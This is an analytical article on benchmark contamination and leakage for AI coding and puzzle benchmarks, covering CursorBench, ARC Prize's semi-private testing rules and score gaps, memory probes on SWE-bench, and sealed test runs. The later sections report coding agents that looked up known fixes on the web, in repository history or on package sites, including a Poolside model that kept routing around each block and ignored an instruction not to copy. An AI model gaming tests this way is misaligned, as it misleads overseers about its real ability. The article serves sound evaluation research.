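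Cursor refreshes the set every few months to follow changes in how developers use agents. The amount of code per task roughly doubled between the first version and the third. In May 2026 Cursor added harder problems in version 3.1. Jain warns that scores are comparable only within a version.

Jain reports that CursorBench separates leading models that score similarly on public benchmarks. He says Anthropic's small Haiku models can match or beat GPT-5 on some of those benchmarks. Similarly, on Scale's public leaderboard, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 39.5%, close to GPT-5's 41.8% and above the newer GPT-5.2's 29.9%. Jain also reports that CursorBench rankings agree better than public benchmarks with how developers fare with each model in Cursor's product. This suggests that the benchmark is useful to Cursor, but no outsider has confirmed it. Cursor wrote the tasks and chose the measures of success,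 and Epoch takes its figures from Cursor's leaderboard.

Jain counts contamination among the reasons why public benchmarks fail to separate models, but the differences between CursorBench and public scores don't measure contamination. Almost everything else differs too, including the harness, the graders, and the length and type of the tasks. The short prompts alone could have a large effect. On SWE-bench Pro, removing the detailed requirements cut two models' scores by about two-thirds, although the underlying tasks and the models' exposure to them were the same. The effect may be smaller on CursorBench because its graders accept a wider range of solutions than fixed tests do. A model that follows detailed specifications well but is poor at guessing what a user means would do worse on CursorBench than on public sets, even if it had never seen a public task.

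The way Cursor collects tasks may also favour some models. A request can enter the set through Cursor Blame only if an engineer committed code that an agent had written for it. Requests that no agent could complete are therefore likely to be missing, and each reference solution reflects the coding style of the model that wrote it. If graders compare new answers with that solution, they may prefer models with a similar style. Cursor also develops its own coding model, Composer, and knows which behaviour scores well on its benchmark. Comparisons between Composer and other companies' models therefore need more caution than comparisons among those other models.

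To measure contamination, Cursor would need matched task sets like those Jarmak describes. It could rewrite a sample of public tasks as short requests and run them with its own harness and graders, alongside private tasks of similar size and type.

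## Semi-private sets and the rules for testing outside models

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, publishes its rules for testing outside companies' models on semi-private tasks and admits that some of these tasks may leak. It has compared public and hidden scores since 2024, and the comparisons show that leaks are hard to detect from scores alone.

### Grid puzzles and interactive games

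Only the newest of the three ARC-AGI benchmarks tests agents. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It receives the puzzle and returns an answer, with no tools and no steps in between.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that nobody tells the agent the goal or the rules. Each turn it sees the grid and chooses an action, such as pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell, and it has to learn from what happens. Its score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

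level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first try. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. ARC Prize stops an attempt at five times the human number, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that completes the first three levels in as many actions as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%.

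### Who receives the tasks

The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper describes those of the newer benchmark:

| Tier | Who receives the tasks | Main use | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | anyone | practice and demonstration | 120 test puzzles, plus training puzzles | 25 games |
| Semi-private | companies whose models ARC Prize tests | official leaderboard | 120 puzzles | 55 games |
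| Fully private | a few trusted partners | prize competition | 120 puzzles | 55 games |

In the prize competition, entrants submit their whole system, which runs on Kaggle without internet access, so the tasks stay on Kaggle. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand out copies of their leading models, so ARC Prize has to send them each task through an API, the interface that lets outside programs use a model. Encryption can protect the task in transit, but the model needs a readable copy, which ends up on computers that the tested company controls or rents.

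For a grid puzzle, the company receives the examples and the question but not the official answer. A good model's reply is usually correct, however, so stored logs become more damaging as models improve. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so a log of that run would have been close to a full answer key. A log of a winning ARC-AGI-3 run would be a complete walkthrough of the game.

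### The safeguards

The main safeguard in ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* is zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to keep the prompts and outputs that pass through its service. ARC Prize requires this of every company whose models it tests. It also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply and works with the companies to prevent accidental data retention. Outsiders can't confirm that a company has deleted everything, so these protections depend on contracts and trust.

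ARC Prize also turns off web search, because a model might copy part of a task into a search query and so reveal it to another company. By default, it gives models no other tools. A company could still let its model use tools behind the API, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls a black box. ARC Prize reads the code of open-source systems that outsiders submit to check that they don't record sensitive information or contact unknown services.

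Testing fewer models limits the number of companies that see the tasks. ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and generally requires a commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month. It says a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build a model that works well in general, not just on the benchmark. That pressure probably discourages the crudest tuning to the benchmark, but the company also benefits from a good headline score. ARC Prize adds that its evaluations are not a development tool, so companies shouldn't expect to have a model scored repeatedly as they improve it.

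Each run on the semi-private set may cost at most $10,000, and ARC Prize runs each configuration once instead of averaging several attempts. The cap does more to protect the foundation's budget than to keep tasks secret, since a cheap run can expose as many tasks as an expensive one. The cap doesn't seem to have held for ARC-AGI-3. In posts collected as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says that Opus 4.8's run went over the limit and that it would introduce a fixed maximum per game. Yet the 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are listed at $17,332 to $49,791 each, or about $358,500 in total. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free credits, so it may have paid much less, but the written cap has no exception for this.

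Each test may leak a little of the semi-private tasks, so ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. ARC-AGI-1 was the only version for more than five years, but ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. A year may already be too long, since GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the benchmark's release.

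### Public and hidden scores in 2024

To detect leaks, ARC Prize tracks the public score minus the semi-private score. If the semi-private tasks leak, scores on them should rise and this gap should narrow.

The gap was already hard to interpret when the foundation introduced its first semi-private set. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared five systems on ARC-AGI-1. The standard errors below assume independent tasks, 400 of them public and 100 hidden:

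| System | Public | Semi-private | Drop in points | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020) | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 |

ARC Prize gave four possible reasons for the lower scores on the hidden tasks: the small number of tasks, contamination, systems fitted too closely to the public examples, and hidden tasks that were harder.

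Only icecuber's 22-point drop is clearly beyond chance, and contamination can't explain it. Icecuber, which won the 2020 competition, is a brute-force search over hand-written operations. It isn't a language model and never trained on web text, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. Its author could have chosen operations that suited the public puzzles, or the public puzzles may have been easier.

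Ryan Greenblatt's system used GPT-4o to write many candidate programs for each puzzle and picked the most promising. It scored about equally well on the public and hidden sets, although GPT-4o on its own lost almost half its score on the hidden set. If GPT-4o had memorised many public answers, Greenblatt's system might also have scored higher on the public set. But the margins of error are too large to settle this, and the system's true score could be several points lower on the hidden set.

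### When is a gap suspicious?

Open-source developers can ask ARC Prize to verify a result on the semi-private set. The foundation accepts a new score if it is close enough to the public score, and the permitted difference depends on the version:

| Version | Permitted difference | Which set ARC Prize expects to be easier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | about equal |
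| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | semi-private |

By this standard, icecuber would have failed in 2024 and the other four systems would have passed.

The 3-point limit looks too strict for sets of 120 puzzles. If a system solves half of each set and the puzzles behave as independent draws, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 6.5 points. The difference would then exceed the limit about two times in three, even without cheating. ARC Prize calibrated the difficulty of the ARC-AGI-2 sets, which should reduce the variation somewhat. Still, an ARC-AGI-2 result outside the limit is weak evidence of cheating.

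Changes over time in the gap between public and hidden scores are also ambiguous. Suppose one model scores 60% on public tasks and 40% on hidden ones, and its successor scores 70% and 62%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 8. The hidden tasks may have leaked and the successor may have trained on them. Or the successor may have made the kind of progress the benchmark exists to detect, if the first model relied on memorised public answers while the successor can solve new puzzles and so does nearly as well on both sets.

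The gap also shrinks when scores approach 100%. A model that scores 98% on the hidden set can do at most two points better on the public one. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 are now in this range, so its gap can no longer reveal much about leaks.

The fully private tasks would help distinguish a leak from real improvement. If the successor scored 62% on the semi-private set but only 45% on an equally hard set that no company had received, a leak would be the likely reason. ARC Prize has such a set for each benchmark, but it can't send those tasks to a closed model without making them semi-private too, so it could use this check only on models it can run offline.

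### Are ARC-AGI-3's public games easier or harder?

In April 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described ARC Prize's public games as intentionally easier for people and AI systems, and the hidden ones as significantly more difficult. But ARC Prize's current testing policy says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so semi-private scores should be higher.

Few models have comparable scores on both sets. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. This fits the April paper better. But there are only 25 public and 55 semi-private games. If a model's results on single games typically differ from its average by 20 points, the standard error of the difference is

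20 × √(1/25 + 1/55) = 4.8 points

The 5.5-point difference could therefore be due to chance. The policy mentions GPT-6 Astra, so ARC Prize revised at least part of it months after the paper and may have changed its view after seeing more results. ARC Prize tracks the gap, so it presumably has the paired scores, but it gives no figures with the claim.

Whether a leak narrows or widens the gap between public and hidden scores depends on which set is harder. Suppose the public games are harder, and a model that hasn't seen the hidden games scores 40% on the public set and 45% on the hidden one. If a leak raises the hidden score to 55%, the gap grows from 5 points to 15. Someone watching for a narrowing gap could miss the leak, and the result would still be within the permitted 15 points.

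### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In June 2026, one of ARC Prize's conditions conflicted with an Anthropic safety measure. Anthropic keeps all prompts to its Mythos-class models, and all their outputs, for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June. The class includes Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, and customers who had zero data retention on other models could not have it on this one. Anthropic explained that some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that checks and deletes each request separately could miss the pattern.

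By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers could read it only through a controlled process, for example after an automatic system had flagged something, and every access was logged. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. The company said it had never trained on business customers' data without permission.

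This did not meet ARC Prize's requirement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also held back their private prompts.

The immediate danger was probably small, because Anthropic had no permission to train on the tasks and few people could see them. But the test could be postponed to avoid the risk of a leak that couldn't be undone. An exception for one company would also have made it harder to insist on the rule with others. Outsiders can't verify a promise to delete the data or a promise to keep it without using it, but the first offers more protection because nobody can later steal or misuse data that no longer exists.

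Because of the decision, Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result in early September, as the programmer and writer Simon Willison noted. This seems to conflict with The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which reported in July that Fable-class models had reached around 20%, according to ARC Prize. That figure may come from the public games, which ARC Prize could send to Anthropic without risk. ARC Prize did test Claude Opus 5 on the semi-private games in July, presumably because the retention rule did not cover that model.

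Anthropic's safety filters also complicated the testing of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters screened each prompt and either refused a flagged one or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index. Even an evaluator who accepted the retention rule therefore had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or the combined system that customers received.

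Anthropic changed its terms in September, when it released Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automatic checks still look for misuse over time, but any warnings go to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from businesses, particularly in regulated industries. The headline slightly overstates the change, because the exception was only for eligible organisations and the 30-day rule remained for others.

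ARC Prize has since published results for newer Fable models, but it is unclear on what terms it tested them. Its *Results* page lists Claude Fable 5.2's scores on all three benchmarks, dated 9 November 2026, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5 itself may also have been tested late. In October, the *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* page on the comparison site AnotherWrapper listed it at 98.5% on the oldest of the three benchmarks, without a test date.

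The new arrangement doesn't fully resolve the question for benchmark maintainers. If ARC Prize kept the logs in its own account, Anthropic's staff wouldn't need to see the tasks, but Anthropic's software would still process them for monitoring. ARC Prize's policy requires zero data retention and doesn't mention customer-held storage.

### From below 1% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. The record then rose to 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September, all on ARC Prize's own harness.

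ARC Prize did not test all the models under the same conditions. When it tested Opus 4.8, it changed the instructions to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because it estimated that retesting them would cost $40,000. Memory between turns matters a great deal in these games. On the public set, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and by summarising old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off.

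ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses when it has both. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general API features open to all customers but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different companies may make comparisons less equal.

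Even the 62.7% result is a very large improvement, and unless the hidden games leaked, Astra can't have achieved it by remembering their solutions. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The program would be useless on games it had no recording of.

A model that has never seen the hidden games could still have trained on similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes fitting a system to particular public games from fitting it to the whole type of game, for example by training on many generated lookalikes. Hiding the test games keeps only the first kind of fitting from raising the official score, because the format has been public since a preview in July 2025. ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit of the second kind by giving the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones and by excluding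 systems built specially for the benchmark from the official leaderboard. It can't tell from outside whether a company's general-purpose model has trained on lookalikes.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the older puzzles. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The paper's direct evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sent the model a puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for them. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show that Google trained on that material deliberately or had any hidden puzzles, because the colour scheme is public.

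Targeting a few example games can help a model greatly on one new game and not at all on another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such gains could raise an average over 55 hidden games a lot without showing how the model would do on a different type of problem.

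### Claude Opus 5 on the Witness games

Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a second private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, which offers a way to check how far the gains extend. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

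Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of this type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public, so it could have trained on similar games, but it hasn't explained the improvement. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, replied that a poor result on one unusual game may be an isolated weakness. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly on Witness, though by less.

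The scoring also makes the two improvements hard to compare. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so a model that halves its number of actions quadruples its score on a level. Unless Witness scores games in the same way, equal progress in skill would raise the two scores by different amounts. The Witness results give some reason to suspect targeting, but showing how much of Opus 5's 30.2% came from targeting would require results for more models and more of Witness's unfamiliar games.

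Comparisons with people have a similar weakness. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The human testers were members of the public with no special training, playing each game for the first time. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, it would be fairer to compare it with people who had played many of them.

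On ARC Prize's results page for October and November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 all scored between 97% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Several smaller models did well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Access to the public format was evidently not enough for these models to do well on the games. But their developers may not have tried to train them for the games, and the leading models may have used the more helpful harness. The page does not identify which harness was used for each result.

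## Memory probes and sealed test runs

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to look directly for why a model scores higher on public tasks than on hidden or newer ones, since the scores alone don't show the cause. In a memory probe, they ask the model about a benchmark task without showing it the code, to test whether it can answer from memory. In a sealed run, they repeat a test with the agent's access to the published answers blocked and measure how far the score falls.

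### OpenAI's questioning of three models

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django\_\_django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, but the release notes for that version weren't available to the developers who first worked on the issue.

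To see how widespread this was, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task in Verified, and published the results in February 2026. The probe ran automatically:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, issue text, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned the tested model for up to 15 turns and adapted its approach to the answers. It could change the model's instructions and even supply the first words of its reply.
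3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in its questions.

All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the issue text for at least some tasks. For the username bug in Django, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the task's ID, yet it replaced `$` with `\Z` in both validators and gave the right file and line numbers. It could hardly have guessed this, but the ID contains the number of Django's original pull request, so Gemini could have learned the fix from GitHub without seeing the benchmark.

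The other two examples OpenAI published are less convincing. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and the question included the purpose of the fix. The answer shows that Opus was trained on the old code, but not necessarily on the fix.

GPT-5.2 received most of an issue's title as a hint and wrote a patch that OpenAI describes as exact, though GPT-5.2 had labelled it approximate. The new lines have the right content but are in the wrong place. The Django developers' fix looks for the username under a second field name before it ends the login attempt, whereas GPT-5.2's patch ends the attempt before that check. It could therefore reject a valid login on a site that identifies people by email address.

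OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks each model had memorized. It also reports no comparison with tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often the judges mistake a good guess for memorization. On SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and weaker signs of contamination, and no model recited a complete gold patch. These results are consistent with the models having had less exposure to SWE-bench Pro, but its patches are also much longer, so they would be harder to recite in full even for a model that had seen them.

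### Naming the right file from the bug report

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used a simpler probe that allows comparison between sets of tasks. They gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. The models saw no code and no list of files. The averages here come from the values in the paper's charts:

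| Tasks | All issues | Issues that don't mention a file path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks (200) | 64% | 57% |
| Newer tasks from the same repositories (217) | 50% | 39% |
| Tasks from seven other popular repositories (245) | 50% | 37% |

The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks. A high score isn't suspicious by itself, because a programmer who knows Django well could often guess where the login code is. The 17-point drop on newer tasks from the same repositories is more telling. With these numbers of tasks its standard error is about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The paper's text gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer tasks, but its chart shows 43% to 59%.)

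Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised individual tasks and are also biased towards the SWE-bench repositories. Their averages support the first claim better than the second, since the models did no better on newer tasks from those repositories than on tasks from other popular projects. Most of the newer issues date from after SWE-bench's collection ended but may predate the models' training cutoffs, so some models may have been trained on them through GitHub. If so, the drop suggests that models are more likely to memorise a fix that appears in a famous benchmark than one that appears only on GitHub.

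The same researchers tested for memorised code by deleting the functions that each fix had changed and asking models to rewrite them. In Claude 4 Opus's answers, 35% of five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) matched the real code on Verified, compared with 18% on the newer tasks. But a bug fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so much of this overlap could come from remembering the old version. The Claude models' answers were only a few percentage points closer to the fixed code than to the buggy code.

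In another test, eight models received the code leading up to each change and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of the Verified tasks. Liang and colleagues didn't repeat the test on newer tasks, so it's unclear how many of those passages were short enough to guess.

Prathifkumar and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a stricter version of the file test, which required them to name every file in the fix. Given only the issue text, the models did this for 63% to 65% of Verified tasks but only 8% to 19% of SWE-rebench tasks from 2025. Larger fixes in SWE-rebench could explain part of that difference, because naming every file is harder when there are more of them.

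The advantage disappeared in the version of the experiment where the models could see a list of the repository's files and had to name at least one correct file. They succeeded on 82% to 84% of Verified tasks and 82% to 87% of SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. On 50 tasks from September, they succeeded on 70% to 74%. An agent in a normal test can list the files itself, so remembering a file's location may save it some searching without adding much to its score.

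### From exposure to points

A probe can show that a model has met a task before, but a model may remember a fix that it would have found anyway. The effect on its score depends on both the number of tasks it remembers and how much the memory helps:

points added = 100 × m × (success rate with the memory − success rate without it)

Here m is the share of tasks that the model remembers, and both success rates refer to those tasks.

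*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for m. Human experts revealed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether it produced details they hadn't yet given. Each model seemed to recall something specific, such as the affected file or the idea behind the fix, in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, it recalled actual lines of the patch or details of the tests.

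Suppose a model remembers patch or test details for 18% of tasks and would have solved 70% of those without that memory. If the memory lets it solve all of them, its score rises by 18 × 0.3, or 5.4 points. If it would have solved only 30%, the gain is 12.6 points. Applying the first calculation to the 65% figure gives 19.5 points, but knowing which file to edit rarely guarantees a solution. The effect could also be close to zero if the model could easily work out the details it remembers.

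The share is also uncertain. A model may reveal an answer under 15 rounds of questioning but never recall it while fixing the bug. It may also fail to recite a patch but still be more likely to choose the right approach because it trained on that patch. As experts reveal more of an issue, the model can also infer details that look like memories. Chen and colleagues report no results for the same questioning on unseen tasks, so they can't say how often the model inferred details instead of remembering them.

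For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated auditor to estimate the probability that each submitted patch came from memory, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's page on SWE-bench, which summarises the model's system card. The auditor looked for verbatim code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If it flagged a problem for any model, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. At the main probability threshold, this excluded 8% to 15% of the problems and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

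This is evidence that recitation doesn't explain most of the lead. It is weaker evidence of how inflated either score is, because two models that benefit equally from memory will keep the same gap between them. The auditor also can't detect when a model reuses the idea of a memorized fix but writes it differently.

### Disguised repositories

Chen and colleagues also measured an effect in points, by making familiar code look unfamiliar. Their software renames a repository's files, classes and functions, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. When the agent uses a new name in a command, the software translates it back, so the agent is still working on the original program. The researchers also rewrote the issue text, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. They ran the tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code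 still had the original bug and no new ones.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, new names alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewriting the issue made little or no difference. The agents also did more work with the new names, mostly searching and reading. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

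Memorised answers explain only part of the drop. Renaming everything in Django would also slow down a programmer who knows it, and knowing a popular framework is a useful skill. Some replacement names may also be misleading, since a ledger is not much like a database query.

To check whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that are newer than the model. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This is a sensible control, but the score was so low that losing 24% of it, as GPT-5.4-mini did on Verified, would mean a drop of only 4.1 points, or four to five tasks. If the disguise changed the outcome on a tenth of the tasks, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a 4.1-point drop. Repeating it with a stronger model would be more informative.

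### Cursor's sealed runs

Jain and his colleagues at Cursor measured run-time lookup on SWE-bench Pro by having a model audit all 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. They gave the auditing model the task and the record of the agent's actions, but did not tell it whether the run had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the merged change or corrected file on the web, and in 9% it had found the fix in the repository's history.

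Cursor then repeated the test with two restrictions. It replaced the repository's history with a single new commit before each run, and it blocked internet access except to approved sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Even if the two runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be only about 2 points.

This drop is much smaller than one might expect from the share of retrieved fixes. The original score corresponds to about 637 solved tasks, and the auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fixes for about 401 of them. The sealed score was only 103 tasks lower. If the auditor was right and the restrictions had no other effect, Opus 4.8 could still solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. It may have looked them up because that was quicker, or it may have solved some of these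 tasks from memory in the sealed run.

Jain also reran several models on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Standard | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

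Sealing changed the ranking as well as the scores. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from second place in this table to last. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between those two models depended on open access.

Opus 4.6 serves as a rough control. It lost less than a point on both benchmarks, which suggests that working without the web or the repository's history isn't much of a handicap. But a newer model might make more legitimate use of online documentation, and some of its drop would then come from losing that documentation rather than from being unable to copy fixes.

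Cursor has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a competing model and promotes its own private benchmark, but its Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro. A more practical concern is that the size of the effect depends on the set-up. Agents looked for existing fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, and Cursor's copies of the task environments predated some of the SWE-bench maintainers' clean-up. Jain also gives no error rate for the auditor.

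### Other checks for looked-up fixes

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, hides the repository's history and blocks GitHub when it runs SWE-bench Pro. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scores 56.7%, against the 53.4% Anthropic reported. CAIS and Anthropic used different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't test sealing directly, but it is consistent with Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 loses few points when runs are sealed. Opus 4.5 also scores almost the same as in Anthropic's report.

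CAIS warns that its restrictions may not catch everything, and the model developer Poolside had the same difficulty. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a Poolside model whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by about 20% over a weekend of training, to around 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had learned to look up fixes in the repository's history. After the team removed that history, the model tried other sources, and when the team blocked GitHub, it searched elsewhere on the web. Telling it not to copy existing solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

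Opus 4.8 looked on package sites, among other places, because later releases of a program contain the fix. Cursor's sealed runs still allowed access to approved package sites, so some published answers may have remained available. If so, the 14.1-point drop understates how much Opus 4.8 gained from looking things up.

Datacurve, the company behind the coding benchmark DeepSWE, also examined runs on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that the company labeled runs "CHEATED" if they passed by reading the answer. At a conference covered by AI Engineer (2026), Shi presented the rates at which models had tried to recover a fix from a repository's history: 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models.

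These figures may be compatible with Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from open access. Shi counted attempts, and an attempt may fail or concern a bug that the model would have fixed anyway. The two teams also used different set-ups. The zero for GPT models does not mean that they never look for answers, because a count limited to repository history would miss web searches. Adams and colleagues describe a GPT-5.4 run on another benchmark that searched the web for a solution.

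People also disagree about where research ends and copying begins. Adams and colleagues point out that finding a similar solved problem is an important engineering skill, and argue that blocking the web makes a test less like the work customers want agents to do. This is a good reason to report open scores alongside sealed ones, but not to rely on open scores alone for old bugs, because an engineer with a new bug can't look up its finished fix.

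### Lookup in fresh and private sets

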